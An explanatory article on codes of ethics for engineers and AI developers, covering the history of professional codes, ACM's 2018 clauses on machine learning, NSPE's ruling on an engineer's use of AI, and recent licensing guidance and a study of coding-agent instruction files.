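# Codes of ethics for AI developers: professional codes, AI principles and company safety frameworks

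## What a professional code of ethics is

A code of ethics is a written set of standards for how the members of a group should behave. Engineering societies in the United States have had such codes since the 1910s. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, adopted its first code in 1972 and rewrote it in 1992 and 2018. More recently, companies, governments and expert groups have written documents specifically about AI, so AI developers may now come across three kinds of text. A professional code is a code of ethics that a professional society or licensing board addresses to individual practitioners. AI ethics principles are general statements of values for AI, such as fairness or transparency. A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

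Professional codes are much older than AI principles and company safety frameworks. Engineers had been arguing about whether to write a code, and what it should contain, for more than a century before the first safety framework appeared.

### Professions, codes and licences

Laas, Davis and Hildt (2022), in *Codes of Ethics and Ethical Guidelines*, define a code of ethics as an authoritative statement of the standards that apply to people "just because they are members of that group". They list six uses for a code. It can set a standard where common sense or custom is no longer enough, teach newcomers the standards, remind experienced members of them, help settle disputes, and let outsiders know what to expect. The sixth use, and the only one that involves punishment, is to justify discipline or legal liability, for instance when a court has to decide what counts as reasonable care in a trade.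 They see little reason to call short, general documents "codes of ethics" and long, practical ones "codes of conduct", since both can be equally binding.

Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) argue in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* that a profession is a group of people who cooperate to serve an ideal better than each could alone, and that its code contains the terms of that cooperation. They reject the more usual view, modelled on law and medicine, that long training, special skills and licences make an occupation a profession. Suppose an employer asks an engineer for something profitable that puts other people at risk. Without a code, she can refuse only on personal grounds, and the employer can treat her scruples as a defect and hire somebody who lacks them. If engineers in general follow a code that puts public safety first, her replacement would refuse too, so the employer has less reason to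 replace her.

Luegenbiehl and Davis use the example of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in January 1986. Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the company that made the shuttle's boosters, had backed his engineers' unanimous advice not to launch in near-freezing weather. His boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded the next morning with seven people aboard. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that by giving way, Lund let down the engineers whose habit of refusing had made refusal possible. As they acknowledge, their argument assumes that engineers mostly behave as the code requires, whether or not they have read it. If they don't, the code has no practical force and Lund had no professional reason to follow it.

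Licensure is a separate, legal requirement to hold a state licence before practising. A licensing board can revoke the licence and with it the right to do the work, whereas a society that expels a member takes away only the membership. Wyoming passed the first American licensing law for engineers in 1907 and Montana the last in 1947, according to Decatur Professional Development (2025), a training company.

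### From the client to the public

In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), asked its board to declare it unprofessional for an engineer to stay in a post after his employer had overruled him on a serious risk to life or property. The board refused. According to ASCE's general counsel, Hoke (2007), its members regarded conduct as a matter of personal honour, and some saw the proposal as an affront. ASCE finally adopted a code in 1914. Its six articles covered an engineer's dealings with clients and other engineers but did not mention the public. The code required him to serve clients as a "faithful agent or trustee" and barred him from undercutting a colleague's fees or advertising in "self-laudatory language".

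The American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a forerunner of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), had adopted a code two years earlier. It made protecting the client's or employer's interests the engineer's "first professional obligation". An encyclopedia overview, *Engineering Ethics*, describes this as the general position of engineering codes before the 1970s. But in *Three myths about codes of engineering ethics*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2001) calls it a myth that the earliest codes ranked loyalty to client or employer above the public interest. The 1912 code gives him some support. Engineers were to make every effort to remedy dangerous defects, and to leave an enterprise that turned out to be of questionable character. However, the code required them to report the defects to the client or employer and stated no duty to tell anyone else. It also held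 that technical criticism did not belong in the public press.

Most engineering codes now begin with the paramount clause, which puts public safety, health and welfare before duties to client and employer. The American Association of Engineers declared the duty to public welfare "paramount to all other obligations" in 1924, as Luegenbiehl and Davis's collection of early codes shows, but this had little effect. In the 1940s and 1950s the common wording was weaker, requiring only "due regard" for life and health. The clause spread in the mid-1970s. The Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body of the engineering societies, wrote it into a new model code in 1974, the year many accounts give for its origin, and ASCE followed in 1976. Weil (2005), in *Engineering Ethics*, describes this change as dissatisfaction with the phrase "due regard".

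Legal pressure and a political scandal also pushed ASCE to change its code. Hoke (2011) recounts that the US Department of Justice had told ASCE in the early 1970s that its ban on price competition broke antitrust law, so the society had to reopen its code. Vice President Spiro Agnew then resigned over an investigation into kickbacks on an engineering contract, and members pressed for a stronger code.

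An early ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, illustrates the priority in practice. A company was building an automated mass transit system, and the assembly failed its final tests. The engineer in charge told his superiors, who replied that the company would ship the equipment anyway to meet its contract and would not tell the client. He objected, but they shipped it. NSPE concluded that he should exhaust every appeal inside the company, warn his employer of what he meant to do, and then tell the client and the responsible authorities, although he had arguably already done enough under the 1912 code. Public safety took priority over his duty of confidentiality. NSPE based the opinion on rules it replaced in 1964, one of which already called the duty to public welfare paramount.

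The current NSPE code, last revised in 2019, opens with six "fundamental canons". In the words of NSPE, lightly shortened, engineers shall:

1. hold paramount the public's safety, health and welfare;
2. work only in areas where they are competent;
3. make public statements only in an objective and truthful way;
4. act as faithful agents or trustees for each employer or client;
5. avoid deceptive acts;
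6. behave honourably, responsibly, ethically and lawfully, so as to enhance the profession's honour, reputation and usefulness.

The 1914 duty to the client is now the fourth canon and is subordinate to the first. NSPE points out that lawyers and physicians, unlike engineers, owe their primary obligation to the client or the patient.

The first canon still needs interpreting. Luegenbiehl and Davis ask whether the Challenger astronauts belonged to "the public", since they worked for the booster company's client. According to Weil, Davis defines the public as people who are helpless before a danger because they don't know about it. On Weil's reading, this would include the Columbia astronauts, who died in 2003 without knowing how badly their shuttle was damaged. "Paramount" is equally hard to interpret, because managers weigh safety against cost and schedule, and no engineer can remove every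 risk. Weil describes a proposal to treat the canon as a threshold, so that a design must reach a certain level of safety before anyone may trade safety against other things.

### Codes that inspire and codes that bind

An aspirational code describes goals for a conscientious practitioner to work towards. An enforceable code names specific acts, so that a committee can decide whether what somebody did broke a rule. Most codes mix the two, which has caused trouble.

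In 1976, ASCE's Committee on Professional Conduct, which handled disciplinary cases, objected to the draft code that introduced the paramount clause, which gave engineers a duty to the public. The committee complained that the draft was full of ambiguous phrases that would be "difficult to enforce", and that it could not have investigated some of its own cases under the new canons. It called one proposed canon, that engineers should associate only with reputable people, "unrealistic and unenforceable". The board rewrote that canon but, according to Hoke, left the rest unchanged. If the committee was right, the revision reduced ASCE's ability to discipline its members.

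Antitrust law pushed in the same direction. A ban on underbidding is easy to check, but it is a restraint of trade. NSPE defended its ban before the Supreme Court in 1978, arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. According to NSPE (2026), the court held that a professional association may not restrict competition on the theory that competition itself harms the public. NSPE deleted the rule, and in 1993, under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, it also dropped its restrictions on truthful advertising. A society can still write precise rules about safety or honesty, but it can no longer use its code to regulate its members' prices.

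The computing profession voluntarily made a similar choice. When ACM rewrote its code in 1992, it changed the code's primary function from monitoring members to educating and guiding them, according to Communications of the ACM's *Making a Positive Impact*. It also replaced rules about specific technologies, which might become outdated, with broad principles. The 2018 version added material on machine learning but kept this broad approach. Members agree to the code each time they renew their membership.

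Aspiration has some value, and short, general codes have practical advantages. They are easier to remember and, as Luegenbiehl and Davis remark, easier to pass, because generality hides disagreement. But two engineers who thought they agreed may then discover their disagreement only in the middle of a crisis.

### Principles and safety frameworks

AI ethics principles began to multiply in the second half of the 2010s. Google published a set in 2018, and the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted another in 2019. A typical list names values such as fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight, with a sentence or two on each. These lists are usually meant for everyone concerned with the technology, from the companies that build it to the governments that regulate it, and they seldom specify what an individual engineer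 should do in a given situation.

Safety frameworks are narrower and more technical. They cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Their characteristic feature is the if-then commitment, in which a company names a dangerous level of ability, called a capability threshold, and promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches it. One example of a threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filtering the model's outputs or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Some frameworks have also included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards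 are not ready.

### Four questions to ask of any such document

These documents are so different that they are hard to compare by their wording, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each: whom does it bind, whose interests does it protect, what triggers a duty, and who can punish a breach?

Davis sorts codes by whom they bind. Some cover every member of a profession, as NSPE's does for engineers. Some, like IEEE's, cover only members of the society that enacted them, and others cover anyone who takes part in an activity, such as using a computer. AI ethics principles are closest to this last type. Safety frameworks don't fit neatly into any of the three, because the party making the promise is a company. NSPE's code, by contrast, applies to "real persons", who cannot use the business they work for as an excuse for breaking it.

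The history above is largely about whose interests a code protects. ASCE's 1914 articles protected clients, and protected engineers from one another. The 1976 canons put the public first. A safety framework is also meant to protect the public, but only from the severe risks the company has chosen to list.

Rules differ in how clearly they define what triggers a duty. Under NSPE's rules, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority, so both the trigger and the required act are definite. "Be fair" has no trigger, and two people can sincerely disagree about whether anyone has breached it. An if-then commitment has a trigger by design, but someone must measure the model's abilities and decide whether it has crossed the threshold, and that person usually works for the company.

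Most engineers and nearly all AI developers are beyond the reach of punishment by any professional body. Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote in 1992 that an engineer who broke her society's code was unlikely to face expulsion or even formal censure, and that most American engineers had no licence to lose. State laws commonly contain an "industrial exemption", which lets employees design their company's products without a licence. Paul Spinden, who led the prosecution of the structural engineers blamed for the fatal 1981 collapse of hotel walkways in Kansas City, called the exemption "the exception that swallowed a profession" in a comment in ETHW's oral history of Walter Elden.

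Software has even weaker ties to the licensing system. The American licensing boards introduced a professional examination in software engineering in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019 because so few people took it. AI developers also come from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields, and need no common qualification to be hired. A University of Oxford project on codes of ethics for AI noted in 2016 that people doing AI research might have no links to an accredited professional body. Joining ACM is optional, and a developer expelled from it could go on training models for the same employer.

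Not having a licence to lose also puts the developer at a disadvantage. A licensed engineer under pressure to approve something unsafe can answer that signing would put the licence at risk, and even an unsympathetic manager has to take that argument seriously. The overview in *Engineering Ethics* points out that most engineers are unlicensed and cannot make this argument. Neither can an AI developer whose company asks them to cut short the testing of a model.

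## How computing societies rewrote their codes for machine learning

When ACM wrote its 1992 code, machine learning had few uses outside research labs. By 2016, when ACM began work on a replacement, programs trained on data were influencing who got a job, a bank loan or bail. Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, wrote in Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* that such programs could produce results biased against whole groups without anyone intending it, and that software could be used in ways its makers had never considered. The 1992 code had asked developers to make sure a program did what they claimed. Pancake wrote that the new version also urged them to look for harmful side effects and possible misuse.

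### What members asked for

A task force led by Don Gotterbarn, an emeritus professor at East Tennessee State University, published a first draft in December 2016 and then two more for comment. ACM's council adopted the final text on 22 June 2018.

Many members asked for definitions of "harm" and "public good", and for principles specifically about AI and cyber security. The task force turned down both requests and gave its reasons in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine. It argued that detailed definitions would make the code more like an algorithm that produces a required action for each situation. It also said that social values change and that professionals ought to be able to interpret such terms themselves. The task force considered principles for particular technologies beyond the scope of a code for everyone in computing, and said members could derive their duties from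 the code's general principles. For example, people working in AI should analyse the possible effects of "self-mutating code" in advance. It planned to cover particular technologies in supporting material, which is easier to change than a code.

Members then objected that Draft 2 did not address algorithmic transparency or systems that learn. Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics* reports that the task force agreed but declined to name these technologies, because it wanted wording that would also fit later ones. Instead it revised principle 1.3, on honesty, and argued that the code now covered technologies "opaque even to their developers". The change was small. ACM's side-by-side comparison of the drafts shows that Draft 2 already called for full disclosure of a system's limitations and potential problems, and Draft 3 mainly added that professionals should be "transparent". The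 final text extends the disclosure to a system's capabilities, but only "to the appropriate parties", so it doesn't clearly oblige a developer to tell the public what a model can do.

Draft 3 added a principle on designing secure systems, 2.9, although the task force had earlier called cyber security too specific. AI never got its own principle. The words "machine learning" appear once in the final code, in the guidance to principle 2.5.

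Some members also questioned how binding the code was meant to be. Draft 3 used "should" 76 times and "must" only three times. The task force replied that principles can conflict, and that someone who "must" follow two incompatible ones breaks the code whatever she does. If she only "should" follow them, she can let one give way and is left to explain her reasoning.

### Unintended harm and systems that society depends on

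Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. Its examples include physical or mental injury, disclosure of information, and damage to property, reputation or the environment. Developers who build a system meant to cause harm must make sure the harm is ethically justified. If they cause harm unintentionally, they must undo or reduce it as far as possible. ACM added the sentence on intended harm to make clear that members could work in the defence industry. Pancake recalled that a weapons designer employed by a government had asked whether the job itself broke the code.

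Under 1.2, professionals should carefully analyse the consequences of "emergent properties of systems", which is the important part of the principle for machine learning. An emergent property arises from the parts of a system working together, without anybody having designed it. Much of what a large language model does is emergent. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text, then test it to find out what it can do. Because 1.2 only calls for careful analysis of such properties, a developer who does this and still misses something hasn't broken the principle, though she then has to help repair the damage.

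Principle 3.7 applies to systems that become part of "the infrastructure of society", for instance in commerce, government, healthcare or education. It is mainly for leaders, who for ACM include anyone with influence over others in an organisation. They should set policies for fair access to the system and monitor how much society relies on it, because their responsibilities are likely to change as more people adopt it. In Draft 2, the task force wrote that there "may be a duty" to develop appropriate standards of care where none existed. From Draft 3 on, the wording was that professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed".

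This is a demanding requirement for AI developers. A chatbot that schools, hospitals and government offices use every day would plausibly count as infrastructure, and its makers could not use the lack of chatbot standards as an excuse. But 3.7 does not specify the level of adoption at which the duty begins, or whether the company, a professional society or a regulator should write the standard.

### Clause 2.5 and risks that nobody can reliably predict

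Principle 2.5 asks professionals for thorough evaluations of computer systems, including their risks. The guidance calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should either reassess them frequently while the system is in use or not deploy it. Professionals also have to report anything that might lead to major risk. The wording changed between drafts:

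| | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that need extraordinary care | "self-changing" | "self-changing" | "machine learning" |
| Future risks that call for reassessment | "unpredictable" | not "reliably predicted" | not "reliably predicted" |
| When to reassess | as the system "develops" | as it "evolves in use" | as it "evolves in use" |
| Reporting of major risks | "should" | "should" | "must" |

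The change from "self-changing" to "machine learning" matters for language models. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so the model does not change as people use it, and a company could have argued that the earlier wording did not cover it. The task force's articles on Drafts 2 and 3 came out before this change and do not explain it. The new wording on prediction also covers more systems, because people can predict a risk to some extent without predicting it reliably.

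ACM does not say what reliable prediction would mean for a large language model, or how far ahead the prediction has to reach. On a loose reading, it is enough to measure how often a model gives false or dangerous answers to a sample of questions, and expect roughly the same rates after release. On a strict reading, the developer would have to foresee the serious failures that occur once users type things no tester tried, some of them search for wording that gets round the safeguards, and business customers connect the model to email accounts or payment systems. Nobody can do this for current models. A reading in between would require a credible upper limit on the harm, even if individual failures remain unknown.

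The strict reading would also cover much ordinary software. In principle 3.5, ACM asks professionals to be aware of "the improbability of anticipating every possible operating condition". A ban on deploying anything with unpredictable risks would therefore have been hard to follow, which may be why the clause includes a choice.

A company breaches the clause only if it deploys a system whose risks nobody can reliably predict and does not reassess those risks frequently. It complies if it releases a language model and keeps monitoring it, or if it decides the model is too unpredictable to release. The same condition applies whether the worst likely outcome is a rude answer or many deaths, and 2.5 does not specify any finding that would oblige a company to withdraw a model after reassessing it.

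Monitoring works reasonably well for harms that appear early and in small numbers, such as biased answers, because the company can correct them before they spread. It works poorly against a rare disaster, since the first sign may be the disaster itself. For that risk, developers would have to rely on other parts of the code. The preamble makes the public good "the paramount consideration", and under principle 1.2 developers should minimise all harm. Principle 2.9 adds that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". Strangely, this is weaker than 2.5, which firmly opposes deploying an unpredictable system without reassessment.

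Two invented cases that ACM (2018) published with the final code suggest how to choose between the options. In one, a company makes Blocker Plus, a filter that keeps harmful web pages from children in schools and libraries. The company adds machine learning that trains the filter on users' feedback. Activists exploit this, and the filter starts blocking pages about gay marriage, vaccination and climate change. ACM finds that using machine learning required extraordinary care under Principle 2.5 and that the company should have protected the filter better against misuse. It concludes that the company must correct the problems but does not suggest taking the filter out of service.

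In the other case, a medical researcher called Quinn has written a tool that links anonymised genetic results, clinical diagnoses and social media posts. Quinn wants to publish the source code so that others can check it for bugs. ACM advises against this because publication would create an unpredictable risk that someone could identify the patients. It suggests sharing the code only on request and under restricted terms.

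The makers of Blocker Plus still control their filter and can repair it, whereas Quinn could not recall the code after publishing it. ACM does not spell out this difference, but frequent reassessment is only useful if somebody can act on the results. On this reading, 2.5 favours monitored release for a language model that a company runs on its own computers and can change or switch off. It supports publishing a model's weights for anyone to download much less, because the developer can keep reassessing the risks but can no longer withdraw the model.

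Even so, Principle 2.5 applies to individual professionals, most of whom do not decide what their company releases. An engineer who tests a model can recommend more monitoring or a delay. If her managers refuse, the only thing she "must" do under 2.5 is report major risks.

### The AAAI, IEEE and software engineering codes

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adopted its own code in January 2019. It copied ACM's text almost entirely, replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". Clause 2.5 is otherwise unchanged. AAAI missed an opportunity to be more specific, because ACM had kept its principles general to cover everyone in computing, while AAAI was writing only for AI professionals. In ACM's code, "extraordinary care" also sets machine learning apart from other software. For an AI researcher who works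 only on machine learning, it is the normal standard, and AAAI adds no detail about what such care involves.

AAAI changed the substance of principle 1.6, on privacy. ACM wants professionals to use personal information only for "legitimate ends" and without violating anyone's rights. AAAI asks them to use it "in accordance with the applicable laws and regulations". Developers often train AI models on text and images that people have put online. Where the law permits this, a developer could satisfy AAAI's sentence but would still have to ask whether her purpose was legitimate under ACM's. The difference is limited because AAAI still requires consent before anyone uses personal information for a new purpose. It also added that people should be able to find out where their data goes for processing.

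IEEE's code is far shorter than ACM's. Its board added a reference to "intelligent systems" in November 2017, while ACM was still drafting its own code. IEEE members agree to improve public understanding of what such systems can do and how they affect society. They also accept the paramount clause and promise to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. IEEE's code has no equivalent of ACM's principle 2.5, which sets a condition for deploying a system whose risks are hard to predict.

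ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also share a code for software engineers that dates from 1999. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, in Communications of the ACM, sets out its eight principles, starting with the public and then the client and employer. One clause, stricter than 2.5, says that software engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. They need that belief before they approve the software, so a promise to monitor it afterwards would not be a substitute. Applied literally to a large language model, this clause could be very hard to satisfy. But it dates from a time when engineers mostly wrote a program's behaviour line by line and could test it against a specification.

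None of these societies appears to have revised its code since 2023, and all four texts are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. ACM's 2018 version seems to be its latest, although its ethics committee's duties include recommending updates. AAAI's website lists January 2019 as the code's adoption date and mentions no later revision. The latest known changes to IEEE's code date from June 2020, and that version (IEEE, 2020) includes a commitment to protect privacy that the 2017 version lacked. The principles listed in IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior* (2026), guidance for people who work on IEEE's technical standards, match the 2020 code. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page still carried the joint software engineering code in August 2026.

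IEEE SSIT's *Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026* (2026) mentions generative AI as a reason for a new annual week of talks and teaching, but announces no change to IEEE's code. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, by contrast, overhauled its code in April 2026, naming the rise of AI among the challenges behind the new rules (ICE, 2026).

The computing societies can defend their inaction. ACM chose general wording so that it would not have to rewrite the code for each new technology. Principle 2.5 applies to language models, though it may not help anyone decide what to do about them.

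### Whether such a code can guide a developer

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* that codes of ethics for software are "barely able to provide normative orientation", meaning they hardly help a developer work out what she ought to do. The argument covers both professional codes, such as ACM's, and AI principles from governments and companies.

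Their main objection is that values are underdetermined. Almost everybody accepts privacy and transparency, but neither value determines what to do in a particular case, and the two often conflict. Suppose a team is designing a location-tracking app. A clumsy first design may leave room to improve both privacy and transparency, but eventually the team reaches what economists call the efficiency frontier, where any gain in one reduces the other. The team has to choose among many possible designs along this frontier. The right choice for an app that checks professional athletes for doping may be wrong for one that gives drivers directions. A code that lists both values doesn't help the team make this choice, even though this is the kind of question that would lead a developer to consult a code.

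Gogoll and colleagues predict that developers will pick whichever value supports what they already wanted to do or is easiest to satisfy. They also expect developers to become indifferent to a code that can justify opposite actions, leave ethics until the product is nearly finished, and fall back on gut feeling. They base these predictions on argument and do not test them. They cite an experiment in which telling participants to consider ACM's code had no observed effect on their decisions, but they leave open whether codes are effective.

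ACM had answered this point before the paper appeared. In its preamble, ACM describes the code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" but a basis for making decisions. Gotterbarn told Xconomy, in *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), that the code was never meant as a complete list of choices and obligations, because new circumstances would bring new problems. ACM therefore added case studies, an advice column called "Ask an Ethicist", and a procedure for working through a case: consider who is affected, analyse which principles apply, review the possible actions and evaluate the decision.

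Gogoll and colleagues quote the preamble and question how the code can be the basis of a developer's deliberation if that deliberation alone settles what to do. But their quotation stops just before ACM says that the public good is the paramount consideration. This ranks the public good above other considerations, so a developer can't claim ACM's support for putting her employer's profit above public safety. The ranking helps much less when both sides of a conflict concern the public good, as with privacy and transparency, so the objection still holds in those cases.

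It also applies to clause 2.5. Two engineers who disagree about releasing a language model can both quote it, one to support release with frequent reassessment and the other to support holding the model back. Gogoll and colleagues would add that the decision isn't really the engineers' to make. In their view, management decides whether to build a product, while developers have some freedom in how to build it. In their example of a robot that cares for old people, the developers cannot decide whether such robots should exist, but they may be able to design one that never needs to store its video of the patient.

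They propose instead that development teams deliberate about ethics throughout a project. A team would identify the values at stake, then ask whether it would want a feature in every similar situation, whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and what attitudes the feature would encourage in users. This is closer to ACM's position than the criticism suggests. In its teaching advice, ACM warns that students tend to seize on one obviously relevant principle and miss the others. It suggests an exercise about Pat, who is writing a bomb's guidance system and thinks careless targeting is acceptable because Principle 1.2 allows justified harm. Students have to search the rest of the code for people and duties Pat has overlooked. ACM and its critics agree that developers can misuse a code by quoting it selectively and that they need practice in ethical reasoning, but disagree about how much the text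 itself contributes.

A code may also help a developer who already knows what is right. Pancake's favourite response to the new version came from a young programmer, who now knew what to tell the boss the next time he asked for "something like that". This is only an anecdote, told by ACM's president, but the programmer wanted support for refusing, and a general principle can provide that even when it cannot settle a hard case.

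## Competence and responsibility for work done with AI

ACM mostly leaves its members to work out what a principle requires in a particular case. NSPE gives engineers more help, because its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the engineering code applies to specific situations. In 2025 NSPE presented one of these cases in its magazine, about an engineer who used AI for two jobs and properly checked only one of the results.

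### Case 24-2

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (No. 24-2) begins with a licensed environmental engineer whose client needed a report on a newly recognised groundwater contaminant. The report had to analyse data from a site the engineer had monitored for over a year. The client also needed plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure at that site. The engineer was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to check drafts had just retired. So the engineer gave the client's information to open-source AI software, which drafted the report, and produced preliminary plans with an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and that the engineer had never used.

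The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for phrases the software might have copied. The engineer looked over the plans only briefly and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The client also noticed that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The engineer had not mentioned AI in either document.

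NSPE ruled that the use of AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. The engineer knew the subject and had checked the text, so the report was still under the engineer's "direction and control", as the code requires of anything an engineer signs. NSPE also found that getting help with the writing was not deceptive. But the engineer had put confidential information into the software without the client's permission, and the report lacked the citations to technical authorities that the code's rule on giving credit requires.

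The finding on confidentiality depends on where the software ran, a detail missing from the case. NSPE treated the upload as "tantamount to placing the Client's private information in the public domain" because the software was open source. But anyone can run open-source software on their own computer without sending the information to anyone else. An online service may store what its users type, whether or not its code is open. An engineer who wants to follow the ruling should find out where the software runs and who keeps the data.

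NSPE ruled that using an AI tool to draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing the plans. Licensed engineers stamp a document with their seal to accept responsibility for it. Responsible charge means that a licensed engineer actively directs the work from conception to completion. Licensing law requires this, and NSPE's code requires engineers to obey licensing law. NSPE added that the missing safety features conflicted with the paramount clause.

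NSPE did not call the engineer in Case 24-2 incompetent. It contrasted the case with an earlier one, Case 98-3. In that case, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, then began offering design services in an unfamiliar field. That engineer lacked the necessary knowledge, whereas the engineer in 24-2 had it but did not apply it to the plans.

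The third ruling, on disclosure, is hard to reconcile with NSPE's reasoning. NSPE wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped the report and design documents" and that this warranted disclosure under the rule on giving credit, but concluded that the engineer had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about the AI use unless the contract required it. It only advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

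NSPE seems to have reached both answers because it compared AI with two different things. Its conclusion treats AI like other design software, such as drawing programs, which engineers don't credit. Its discussion treats AI as more like an engineering intern, and cites an older opinion that engineers must acknowledge significant contributions by others. One could reconcile the passages by reading "warranting" as a recommendation, but the credit rule uses the word "shall", so disclosure is compulsory if the rule applies to AI at all. Engineers can satisfy either reading by disclosing their use of AI.

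### Newer rules on using AI

State licensing boards have started to write their own rules. In July 2025 North Carolina's board published *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which explains what responsible charge requires when a licensee uses AI. The licensee must control the work directly, oversee all the data that goes into the AI, and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

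The requirement to reproduce the output is stricter than anything in case 24-2. It makes sense for a routine calculation, which the engineer could do by hand and uses AI only to save time. It is harder to apply to a program that compares thousands of designs, or one that finds a pattern in sensor readings that no person would see. Read literally, the guidelines allow engineers to use AI to work faster, but not to do work they couldn't do alone.

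North Carolina's guidelines also call for detailed records of inputs, outputs and checks. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) explains that an earlier change to the state's rules put the burden on licensees to demonstrate that they were in responsible charge. An engineer who checked an AI's work carefully but kept no evidence could therefore struggle to answer a complaint. The guidelines don't require the engineer to tell the client about the AI.

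Most other American guidance is less specific. In a 2025 position statement, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the state boards belong, asks licensees to check AI outputs independently, forbids them to use AI to practise outside their competence, and encourages each board to write its own rules. Idaho's licensing board sent the statement to its licensees with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that the statement is not law or rule in Idaho.

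Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) added AI clauses to its code itself in the overhaul it announced in April 2026. The clauses are in the guidance notes and glossary, and none of the six rules in ICE (2026) mentions AI. But ICE warns that an act contrary to the guidance is "likely to breach one or more of the Rules", so members can't treat the clauses as optional advice.

Several of these clauses resemble the American ones. Members cannot delegate accountability to AI, must understand the limitations of a tool whose data they interpret, and must pay particular attention to AI-aided work they supervise. They must also select data to avoid introducing or amplifying bias. ICE goes further than NSPE on two points.

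The first is disclosure. ICE members "must disclose the level of their use of AI", and the glossary counts copying from AI without attribution as plagiarism. The disclosure rule settles the question that NSPE answered both ways, but ICE doesn't specify who should receive the disclosure or which uses are too minor to mention. Taken literally, the rule could cover AI spelling correction.

ICE also requires members to justify using AI at all. The use must be proportionate to the risk and in the public interest, "with clear benefits relative to alternative methods". NSPE and North Carolina assume that an engineer may use AI under proper supervision. Under ICE's code, the engineer in case 24-2 would have had to disclose the AI in both documents. Even if the engineer had checked the plans carefully, they would also have had to explain why an unfamiliar drafting tool was better than the usual way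 of drawing up plans.

All these bodies agree that the engineer remains responsible. ASCE's policy (2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable", and Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) describes the responsibility for signing off work as personal. The practical problem for licensing boards is how to judge a complaint. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, proposes that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool and whether the licensee used it properly, supervised it and accepted full responsibility for the result. Cornett also recommends that firms start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence before using it on any work an engineer will seal.

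These rules fit a tool that produces a draft for the engineer to read, but they fit AI agents less well, because agents carry out many steps on their own and may make design choices that the engineer never sees. An NSPE working group was still studying how agents affect engineers' obligations when it held the online event *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026) in October.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

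Programmers already use agents widely, mostly without a licence or a professional rule about how to supervise them. Many write their own rules in instruction files, which the agent reads before or during its work. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects on GitHub. They used two language models to look for statements matching any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and compared samples of the results with human judgements.

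Ethics-related statements appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Accountability was the most common subject, in 20.6% of files, followed by transparency, privacy and security, and reliability. Fairness appeared in 5.6%, and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment in 0.6%.

The 39.4% total probably overstates how much programmers were thinking about ethics. The researchers counted any instruction whose content matched a principle. A rule to keep passwords out of published code therefore counted as privacy and security, although most programmers would call it ordinary good practice. When they read 93 files on fairness, they found rules about translation and accessibility for disabled users but none about discrimination or bias.

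The researchers also read 95 of the files on accountability closely. One file could ask for more than one kind of human involvement:

| What the instructions ask of a person | Share of the 95 files |
|---|---|
| Approve an action before the agent takes it | 60% |
| Make a decision, for example when a task is unclear | 41% |
| Take ownership of the contribution, for example by signing it off | 18% |
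| Review the finished output | 16% |

Accountability therefore mostly means that the agent waits for a person's approval, typically before it applies a change or does something irreversible such as deleting files. This can prevent serious damage, but a person can approve an action without understanding it. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people using AI coding assistants often wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure.

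Approval alone would fall well short of responsible charge under NSPE's standard for engineers. Instructions that make the agent stop and ask whenever there are several options come closer, because a person then makes the design decision. One project requires that a human "review, understand, and be able to explain every change" before submitting it. This is similar to North Carolina's expectation that licensees can answer questions about their engineering decisions, although presumably no licensing board enforces the project's rule.

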